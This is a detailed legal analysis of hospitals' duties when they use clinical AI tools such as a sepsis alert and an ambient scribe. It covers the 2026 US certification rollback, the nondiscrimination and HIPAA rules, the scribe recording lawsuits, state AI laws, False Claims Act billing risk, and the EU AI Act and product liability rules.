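In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026, and cuts 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Its decision support section removes the requirements that developers disclose source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools, and keep the attributes and risk management under review (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, and the disclosure requirement formally applies until then.

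According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC also had not seen benefits that justified the cost, and it noted that the requirements applied to relatively few developers (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*). The law firm Reed Smith adds that the proposal fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole, including the model card changes, will save $1.55 billion.

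Most commenters on the model card proposal opposed it. Some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because the cards mainly serve the committees that choose, buy and oversee a hospital's tools. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label.

Section 92.210 puts its duties on the hospital, which can meet them with a card that one analyst reads before purchase and again after each update. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence about whether the cards were useful, though ONC is very likely right that a nurse on a night shift does not read about training data. The limited number of developers is also partly an argument for the requirement, because a rule for a few record vendors reached a great many hospitals. Most hospitals that use predictive models get some of them from their record vendor.

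ONC had also planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but it dropped that plan after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that providers feared they would have to verify those features themselves, and that small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to write such terms into a contract. Gayed defends keeping these criteria while cutting the AI disclosure rules, arguing that features buyers cannot easily verify stay under federal rules, while the way a vendor explains its AI is a design choice for the market. That makes ONC's reasoning harder to follow, because a hospital can't easily verify a model's training data either. It can test how an alert behaves on its own patients, but those tests won't show which patients the model was trained on if the vendor doesn't disclose it.

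The two bodies of law that ONC names cannot replace the model card either. The FDA has never reviewed many of the sepsis alerts in use. The nondiscrimination rule applies to them, but it binds the hospital and gives it no right to information from the vendor. So it matters how much of that rule is still in force.

### How much of the nondiscrimination rule is left

On October 22, 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. Section 92.210 is not on the list of affected provisions that HHS published in the Federal Register on June 2, 2026, and HHS states that the other provisions "remain in force". The ruling does narrow the meaning of "sex" in 92.210, because one of the vacated provisions had defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS will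 therefore not use the rule against a hospital whose alert works badly for transgender patients as such. The ruling does not change how the rule applies to an alert that scores men and women differently.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS's regulations under it had long covered *disparate impact*, meaning a neutral practice that unintentionally harms one group more than another. On July 23, 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under those regulations, effective immediately. It argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals and others to balance outcomes by race. The Office for Civil Rights will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it decides whether discrimination was intentional.

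HHS did not mention Section 1557 in its announcement, and the effect on that law is open to argument. In *Schmitt v. Kaiser* (2020), which HHS cited in its 2024 rule, a federal appeals court held that Section 1557 borrows only the protected traits and enforcement mechanisms of Title VI and three other statutes. On that reading, a new definition of discrimination under Title VI does not automatically apply to Section 1557. But because HHS now thinks Title VI covers only intentional discrimination, it is unlikely to bring a race case under Section 1557 based on unequal results alone. An executive order already gives such cases low priority.

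The Title VI rule matters most for tools that rely on proxies. If a model uses past spending and no one intended it to disadvantage Black patients, a federal case against the hospital is now much less likely. The rule matters less for a tool that takes race as an input, because such a tool treats patients differently on purpose, whatever the motive. Paragraphs (b) and (c) target these tools. They require effort rather than equal outcomes, so the office can find a breach without proving disparate impact. Title VI does not cover age, sex or disability, so the new rule does not change the analysis of the sepsis alert.

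The rule may also change which remedies are legally safe. If a hospital finds that its alert misses more Black patients and lowers the threshold only for them, the Office for Civil Rights could treat that as intentional discrimination. Its director, Paula Stannard, has said that HHS will not pressure hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Replacing the faulty input or lowering the threshold for everyone avoids a race-based threshold.

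The letter that lists the factors for reasonable efforts is dated January 10, 2025, ten days before the change of administration, and was signed by Stannard's predecessor. Its present standing is uncertain. HHS does not mention it in the June notice on the court ruling or the July announcement on Title VI. Its reading of pulse oximeters conflicts most with current policy because it rests on an unintended effect. The letter only explains the rule, so if HHS withdrew it, the duties in 92.210 would still apply, but hospitals would know less about what the office considers reasonable. For now, the five factors are a sensible checklist, but following them does not guarantee that the office will consider a hospital's efforts reasonable.

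Anyone can file a complaint with the Office for Civil Rights, which can investigate, review a hospital's compliance and negotiate a settlement. Neither HHS's June notice nor its July announcement mentions a case over a decision tool. Patients have limited means to enforce the rule themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue over unintended discriminatory effects under the Title VI regulations, and a patient would probably have trouble suing only because a hospital kept no register of its tools. A hospital that neglects section 92.210 therefore seems unlikely to be penalized at present. The risk could rise again, since HHS issued its first Section 1557 rule in 2016 and largely replaced it in 2020 and again in 2024. If a later administration asks for records that a hospital didn't keep, they will be hard to reconstruct.

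From December 28, the hospital must still find out whether its sepsis alert uses a protected trait, but federal certification rules will no longer require its record vendor to disclose this. The vendor may keep publishing its model cards, and a hospital can require the same 31 attributes in its purchase contract. The simplest step before the requirement ends is to save a copy of every model card the record system displays. The copies will document the versions now in use, but they will go out of date with the next update.

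Although the Office for Civil Rights expects less of small hospitals, they are in the weakest position because they are the least able to get a vendor to agree to disclosure and have the fewest staff to test an alert themselves.

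## Privacy, recording, disclosure and billing duties

The ambient scribe needs no FDA review as long as it only drafts notes, and it may also fall outside the federal nondiscrimination rule on decision tools. But it records what patients tell their doctors and sends the audio to another company, so federal privacy law, state recording law and a growing set of state AI laws apply to it. The rules on Medicare claims also apply once a note supports a bill.

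### Before the scribe goes live

HIPAA's privacy and security rules bind hospitals and their *business associates*, the companies that handle identifiable patient information on their behalf. The scribe's developer is a business associate because it receives recordings in order to write the hospital's notes. The developer of the CT program is also one if scans pass through its servers or its engineers can open them. The developer is not a business associate if the program runs only on the hospital's machines and the company never sees patient data.

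The hospital must sign a *business associate agreement* before it sends the developer any patient information. The agreement states what the developer may do with the information and requires it to secure the information, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same terms and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. The subcontractor term matters for a scribe because the developer may rent servers from one company and send transcripts to a language model run by another. HHS enforces the requirement to sign an agreement even when nobody has misused the records. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle a case over giving a vendor the X-rays and details of about 17,300 patients without an agreement.

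HHS can also penalise a business associate directly, but this does not release the hospital. A hospital that learns of a pattern of violations by its developer must take reasonable steps to stop it and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible. The hospital can also owe penalties for violations by a developer that acts as its agent. Whether the developer is an agent depends largely on how far the hospital controls the way it works.

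The hospital must also carry out its own *risk analysis*, an assessment of the threats to all the electronic patient information it holds. A developer's security certificate covers only the developer's systems, not the doctors' phones that record the visits, the staff accounts that open the transcripts or the link to the health record. For the scribe, the hospital needs to know where each copy of the audio goes, who can open it and when the developer deletes it. It must also review its security when its operations change, for example when the developer starts keeping audio after an update that it used to delete.

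### Training models on patients' records

HIPAA lets a hospital use records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient, and this covers drafting notes. The developer may generally do with the records only what the hospital could, apart from some uses for its own management and legal obligations. Using them to fix a fault in the transcripts it produces for that hospital is easy to justify, but using them to train a product it sells to everyone else is much harder. The Privacy Rule does not mention model training, so uses between these two are open to argument. If the developer offers a lower price in return for recordings it can use for itself, the exchange could count as a sale of patient information, which requires each patient's written authorisation.

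Developers often rely on *de-identification* instead, because HIPAA does not protect data that cannot reasonably be traced to a patient. A developer can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier or have a qualified expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The list includes voice prints, so deleting names from a recording is not enough. The developer needs the hospital's permission to de-identify records, and a standard agreement may grant it in one line. A hospital that does not want developers to train on its patients' visits should therefore prohibit both training on identifiable records and de-identifying records for training.

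A lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that recordings of patient conversations went to the servers of the scribe company Abridge, which used them to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The parent who sued has two children who received care there, including mental health services, and says nobody told the family that the scribe tool was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its technology complies with HIPAA. Ohio generally allows one participant in a conversation to record it, which may be why the suit emphasizes what happened to the recordings afterwards.

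### Who notifies whom after a breach

Suppose an intruder copies a month of unencrypted recordings from the scribe developer's servers, and the developer discovers this on March 1. The developer must notify the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days, so by April 30 at the latest. The hospital must then notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of learning of the breach, which could be as late as June 29. If the developer is the hospital's agent, the law treats the hospital as having learned of the breach on March 1, so its deadline is also April 30.

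If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell HHS when it tells the patients. It can report smaller breaches to HHS once a year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell prominent local media. The hospital may delegate these notices to the developer, as HHS confirmed after the 2024 attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare. The hospital is still responsible if the developer fails to send them.

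State deadlines can be much shorter. California gives a licensed hospital 15 business days after detecting a breach to notify patients and the state health department, so a hospital there can't accept a contract that lets the developer wait 60 days to report one. The indemnity clause separately governs whether the developer pays for the notices.

### Lawsuits over recorded visits

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but HIPAA does not override stricter state privacy laws. California is one of roughly a dozen states that generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

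*Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm Potter Handy filed in a California federal court on April 8, accuses the health systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare of recording visits without valid consent. The three plaintiffs, all patients, allege that clinicians used Abridge on phones or tablets to record whole conversations, and that the audio went to outside servers, which produced draft notes. They also allege that the health systems had no standard procedure or script for obtaining consent and gave patients no reliable signal that they were being recorded. Their claim that people connected with Abridge could open recordings for purposes such as quality checks and improving models is made "upon information and belief", meaning they do not yet have direct proof.

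The complaint relies on three privacy statutes:

| Statute | Alleged violation | Damages the complaint cites |
|---|---|---|
| California Invasion of Privacy Act, section 632 | Recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is more |
| California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Disclosing medical information without written authorisation, and failing to protect it | $1,000 per patient without proof of loss, plus any actual loss |
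| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting the conversation | Up to $10,000 per person |

The plaintiffs also plead unfair competition and intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law privacy claim. They count every recorded visit as a separate violation of section 632. If each visit is a separate violation, a hospital that recorded 10,000 visits without valid consent would face $50 million under section 632 alone, even if no patient had lost any money.

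The complaint does not name Abridge as a defendant. Section 632 applies to someone who records a conversation they take part in, so the patients could win that claim without proving what Abridge did with the audio. The patients allege that the clinicians switched on the recorder and that the health systems chose the tool and failed to set up a consent procedure. The medical confidentiality act also places its duties on the healthcare provider. Abridge publishes a script that clinicians can use to ask for consent, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, so a hospital whose staff never asked would have trouble blaming the developer.

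The health systems have plausible defences to some of the claims. The medical confidentiality act lets a provider share information with a company that processes medical data for it, so that claim may depend on whether Abridge used the recordings for its own ends. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is usually enough, and the doctor consented, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the recording was made to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The section 632 claim looks strongest, because only the patients' own consent would be a defence to it. When Paul Hastings' *AI transcription tools* discussed the suit, it had not yet reached a motion to dismiss, where a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, and no court had tested the plaintiffs' account.

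Jose Saucedo, a patient, brought an earlier suit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that he learned of the recording when he read the notes from a July 2025 appointment. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that the complaint also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting patients' consent. If that is true, the hospital has a false medical record as well as an unlawful recording. A consent statement that software adds to every note is not evidence that anyone asked a particular patient.

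Suits have also spread beyond California. Plaintiffs in a Pittsburgh class action involving Abridge and Allegheny Health Network argue that recording visits violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*).

Courts have reached mixed results on similar technology outside the exam room. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes two rulings on software that analyses telephone calls. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a federal court in California let a claim under the state's privacy act proceed against the software company, holding that the company's ability to use the calls for its own purposes was enough. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretap claim over calls to dental clinics because listening and transcribing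 were part of the phone provider's ordinary business, but it left the plaintiff free to try again.

*Lisota* may not help a hospital much, because the exception it applied protects companies that carry communications, and an AI scribe does not carry the conversation between a doctor and a patient in the same room. In August 2026 a California judge allowed interception and eavesdropping claims to continue against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes online meetings. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. A patient in an exam room should be able to show that expectation more easily than someone in a business meeting.

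A Washington state judge ruled that a patient had no right to an ambient AI recording, reasoning that the audio serves administrative purposes and resembles handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. The ruling also leaves patients with less evidence when they think the note is wrong.

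Alston & Bird, a law firm that analysed the Sutter suit, sees patient consent and sound procedures as ways to reduce the risk. In a state that requires everyone's consent, the clinician should ask the patient before switching on the scribe, and also ask any relative who joins the conversation. The clinician can then personally document the answer, and type the note if anyone refuses. A hospital could compare a sample of notes with the audio to check whether clinicians asked.

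### State laws on AI in care

The recording suits rely on statutes that long predate AI scribes. Several states have since passed laws about AI itself, which mostly require hospitals and clinicians to tell patients about its use.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Label clinical messages written by generative AI and explain how to reach a human | Action by the state licensing agency or medical boards | In force since January 1, 2025 |
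| Texas SB 1188 | Health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Review AI-created records and tell patients about the AI | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending on intent | In force since September 1, 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Providers that use AI in care | Tell the patient no later than the first treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, after 60 days to correct it | In force since January 1, 2026 |
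| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses whose automated technology materially influences significant decisions about consumers | Duties include meaningful human review | Enforcement by the attorney general; the state's consumer act generally allows up to $20,000 per violation | Starts January 1, 2027 |

California's rule does not require a label on a message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. The scribe's note needs no label because it goes into the record and is not a message to the patient. But if the scribe also drafts a summary that the hospital sends to the patient after the visit, the summary needs a label unless such a provider has read and reviewed it. Messages about appointments or bills are also exempt. The statute does not define how careful the review must be, and a hurried doctor may approve a message after a glance.

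The Texas laws have no such exception, so a clinician's review does not remove the need to tell patients. A Texas hospital with the same three tools would probably have to disclose all of them under HB 149, because it uses each one in relation to care. The provision for healthcare providers sits in a section that otherwise deals with government agencies, so a private hospital could argue that it is not covered, but disclosing is much cheaper than testing that argument in court. The duties under SB 1188 fall on individual practitioners, but an emergency doctor can hardly tell patients about a sepsis alert unless the hospital has explained what the alert does. Neither law gives patients a right to sue for a missing disclosure.

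Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect, and its replacement became law on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new act focuses more on the results of automated decisions than on the technology (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, considers it narrower than the old act but still significant for the systems it covers.

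It is hard to predict whether the Act will cover a sepsis alert. A nurse and a doctor decide what to do after the alert, so the hospital could argue that the software does not materially influence the decision, but the hospital bought the alert to do exactly that. The state's draft rules contain a presumption about material influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for that presumption to be narrowed and for at least a year to comply. The attorney general has kept the January date and offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the attorney general's later decisions.

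### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal attempts to remove these obligations have achieved little. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take a moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to put financial pressure on states. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can do that. A federal bill to override state laws was still stuck in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). The article's title is out of date, because Colorado had already repealed the act it refers to.

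The pressure may have had more effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the legislature replaced the act a month later. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. Since the suit challenged the old act, a hospital shouldn't assume the suspension will protect it under the new one. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's law to start on January 1, along with new California rules on automated decisions. The California rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act, which generally excludes nonprofit hospitals and medical records already covered by health privacy law.

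A federal law aimed at state AI statutes would also probably not block the recording suits, because the California and Pennsylvania statutes apply to hidden tape recorders as well as AI scribes. Those statutes let patients sue for fixed sums, so for now they expose a hospital to much larger payments than the AI disclosure laws do.

### Billing Medicare from a note that software drafted

The hospital also uses the scribe's notes to justify its bills. Medicare pays more for a complex office visit than for a simple one, and the billing level depends mainly on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the time spent. If the scribe records that the doctor adjusted a heart drug when the patient only mentioned taking it, the visit can look more complex than it was. Some scribes also suggest the billing code.

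The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the claim is true. The hospital submits the claim and receives the money, so it is responsible for the claim's accuracy. The government can also pursue a software company that causes false claims, but this does not excuse the hospital.

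An honest mistake does not violate the False Claims Act, so a hospital that relied on a reputable AI scribe has a real defence the first time the tool gets a visit wrong, but that defence weakens with each warning. Suppose auditors find that the suggested codes are too high in one visit out of eight, and managers keep accepting them because revenue has risen. If the excess was $40 on each of 5,000 visits, the government's loss is $200,000 and triple damages are $600,000. Per-claim penalties could in theory exceed $70 million, although settlements usually come to far less. Even when the original claim was innocent, the hospital must return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, with extra time for a good-faith investigation. Knowingly keeping the money can also violate the Act.

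The closest recent case involved ordinary software. Vohra Wound Physicians, a national group of wound-care doctors, agreed in November 2025 to pay $24 million to settle a False Claims Act suit. The Justice Department alleged that Vohra programmed its own record system to bill Medicare for surgical removal of tissue when its doctors had done a cheaper, non-surgical procedure, and to generate notes that supported the higher charge. The settlement did not determine liability. Vohra allegedly designed its system to overbill, whereas a hospital that buys a scribe would more likely face a claim that it ignored the scribe's errors. The hospital's audits would therefore be important evidence, and if it never compares billing codes with what happened in the visit, it may appear to have deliberately avoided finding errors.

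## Duties of hospitals in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates the buyer of clinical AI directly. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns duties to the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and fewer duties to the *deployer*, here the hospital. Most of the hospital's duties under the Act don't start until August 2028, and a pending reform of device law could remove them before then. England has no AI statute, but the NHS requires hospitals to write their own safety case for the software they buy.

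### Which clinical tools are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and a clinical tool can fall into that class in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent testing body must assess before sale. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires that assessment for nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Under Article 6(2), a tool is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare.

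If the example hospital were in Lyon, its CT program and its sepsis alert would both be high-risk devices. EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support, so a vendor would struggle to argue that the alert is exempt from review because a nurse can check its reasoning. The scribe would probably fall outside both routes as long as it only drafts notes.

### When the duties start

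The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the Act's high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

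Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. That is a fair description of Article 26, which contains the hospital's main duties and which the amendments barely changed. But the delay has lasting effects, because the Act will cover a high-risk system first sold before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the developer sold the first unit of that model. A private clinic could therefore install a sepsis alert in 2030 and have no duties under Article 26, provided the vendor first sold that model in early 2028 and has not significantly redesigned it since.

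Systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The Act leaves open whether a public hospital is a public authority for this purpose, so a public hospital would be wise to plan to comply by then.

An emergency triage tool can be both a medical device and an Annex III system. The amendments require the developer of such a tool to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but they don't specify which of the two start dates applies, so the cautious choice is the earlier one.

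### Device law may take the hospital's duties away

The July amendments also tried to reduce the overlap between the Act and product laws. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that developers do not have to meet similar requirements twice. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which concern the system's design and the duties of developers and sellers. It does not cover Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to reduce a hospital's duties as a deployer.

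A separate reform could remove hospitals' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act for medical devices. On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the device regulations (COM(2025) 1023). Most commentary has dealt with relaxed risk classes and the end of fixed five-year recertification, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The more important change for hospitals would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only the Act's classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some final provisions apply to products in Section B, so Article 26 would not apply to medical devices.

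Lawmakers have already done this for machinery. In the July amendments, they put machines in Section B and told the Commission to write the Act's requirements for system design, quality management and incident reporting into machinery law. They didn't tell it to carry over the deployer's duties. If lawmakers treat medical devices the same way, manufacturers would still have to meet AI requirements through device law, but hospitals' duties on oversight, input data and logs would disappear unless national law imposed them.

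TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a statement by the association of German testing companies, warns against such an exit from the Act. The association's members earn money from testing, but the warning is consistent with the text. The relaxed risk classes could have a similar effect, because a device that no longer needs an independent assessment is no longer high-risk under Article 6(1). RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The proposal is not yet law. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and member states must also agree.

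### What Article 26 will require

Unless that reform intervenes, Article 26 requires a hospital to do the following with each high-risk tool:

- take measures to ensure that staff use it according to the developer's instructions;
- assign its oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for the job, and support them;
- ensure that input data under the hospital's control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose;
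- monitor it, and if following the instructions may endanger people, suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers before it introduces a tool that will affect them.

Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the developer's instructions, which gives the manual nearly the force of law. If the manual restricts the CT program to adults, using it on children breaches Article 26 even if no child is harmed. A developer can also write instructions that no ward could follow, such as requiring a doctor to review every score within five minutes. A hospital should therefore read the manual before signing the contract and ask for changes to any instruction it can't carry out.

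Oversight requires authority as well as training. If a hospital's protocol forbids a nurse to call the emergency team unless the score is high enough, the nurse can't override a score that is too low. The Act lets the hospital decide how to organise its staff for oversight.

Purchased tools often fail because of their input data. For example, a laboratory might switch from reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, so that a normal result of 1 becomes 88. A sepsis alert that still expects the old units will treat a healthy patient as having severe kidney failure. The developer may have designed the model well, but the laboratory feed belongs to the hospital.

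Patients often sue years after an injury, so six months is a short time to keep logs. A hospital that deletes the alert's logs after seven months may comply with the Act but have no logs to show a court. The duty also does not cover logs that only the developer controls.

Article 26 does not expressly require a hospital to test a tool on its own patients before relying on it. Its duty to inform the people affected covers Annex III systems, but not tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The Lyon hospital would therefore have to tell emergency patients that software helps rank them, but the Act would not require it to mention the CT program. EU data protection law separately requires a hospital to explain how it uses patients' data.

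A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

### The rights assessment in Article 27

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, which can include private hospitals, to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe how and how often the hospital will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how staff will oversee the system, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. The hospital must then notify the national authority of the results.

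This duty also covers only Annex III uses. The Lyon hospital would need an assessment for triage software in its emergency department but not for its CT program. Under the July amendments, a hospital can reuse parts of the data protection assessment it often has to carry out anyway, and the EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire.

### Staff training applies already

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers every AI system, including the scribe. It first required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 it has required them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and lawmakers added that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level. The measures must still suit the staff's knowledge, the setting and the patients concerned. A hospital that showed every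 employee the same video would find it hard to defend that as sufficient training for nurses who act on a sepsis score.

The Act sets no fixed maximum fine for breaching Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law. Training records may matter more in a negligence case, where a patient's lawyer will ask what the nurse had learned about the alert's errors.

The amendments also added Article 4a, which exceptionally allows a hospital, as a deployer, to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data must not be enough for the purpose. The hospital must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The article does not require hospitals to look for bias, whereas section 92.210 in the US requires them to make an effort to do so.

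### When a hospital changes the tool

Under Article 25, a hospital takes on the provider's duties if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. As in US device law, choosing an alert threshold the developer allows should not count as substantial, while retraining the model probably would. A doctor who turns a general-purpose chatbot into a diagnostic tool could also bring the hospital under Article 25.

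The original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system, but the July amendments specify that it must still give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Under the amendments, breaching these duties can also lead to fines. The duties do not apply if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording.

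Device law contains a parallel rule. Article 16 of the Medical Devices Regulation imposes the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance. Article 5(5) offers health institutions an exemption for devices they make and use themselves, but the hospital must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. It must also work under a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, review experience from its use, and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

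A Lyon hospital that builds its own sepsis model could use this exemption only if it can explain why commercial models are inadequate. Two hospitals in the same group could not share the model if they are separate legal entities. The exemption also spares the hospital an independent assessment. Because Article 6(1) of the AI Act treats a model as high-risk only if it requires such an assessment, a model built this way appears not to be high-risk under that article. The hospital's own engineers would then face lighter AI rules than an outside vendor, which seems hard to justify. The Commission's 2025 proposal would loosen some of the exemption's conditions in Article 5(5).

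### The Product Liability Directive

The EU covers compensation for injured patients in its revised product liability law, not in the AI Act. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 requires member states to adopt new rules in national law by December 9, 2026, for products sold or put into service after that date. The new rules require a manufacturer to compensate a person injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Tools that came onto the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software.

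The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or on the developer's servers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. For a product meant to prevent harm, they may also consider any failure to prevent that harm, which helps a patient whose sepsis the alert missed. The developer remains responsible for defects that its updates cause, and for failing to provide needed safety updates while it controls the software.

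Because patients would otherwise struggle to prove how a model failed, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once a patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

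The alert might not fire even though a patient's readings meet the developer's own criteria for sepsis. If no expert can explain why, even after the developer discloses its test results and the model's design, a court could presume a defect. The developer may rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the hospital had disconnected the laboratory feed. That defence would help the patient build a negligence claim against the hospital.

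The developer owes the patient the same amount even if a nurse also made a mistake. It may have to pay the full amount and then claim a contribution from the hospital under national law. It also cannot use its licence terms to exclude the patient's claim.

A hospital that only uses a defective product is generally not liable as its manufacturer, but national law may still require it to compensate patients. In *Dutrueux*, decided in 2011, a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a 13-year-old during surgery at the university hospital in Besançon. French law makes public hospitals liable without fault for failures of the equipment they use. The EU's Court of Justice held that the earlier product liability directive allowed this, as long as the manufacturer could still be held liable. A French public hospital may therefore have to compensate a patient harmed by a defective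 alert, even if it took every care in choosing and maintaining it.

A hospital can also become the manufacturer. Article 8 of the directive extends a manufacturer's liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. This clearly covers a hospital that retrains a model and sells it to others. If the hospital uses the retrained model only on its own wards, its liability as a manufacturer depends on whether that use counts as "putting into service" a new product in the course of a commercial activity. A public hospital could dispute both points. A hospital that counts as the manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not change.

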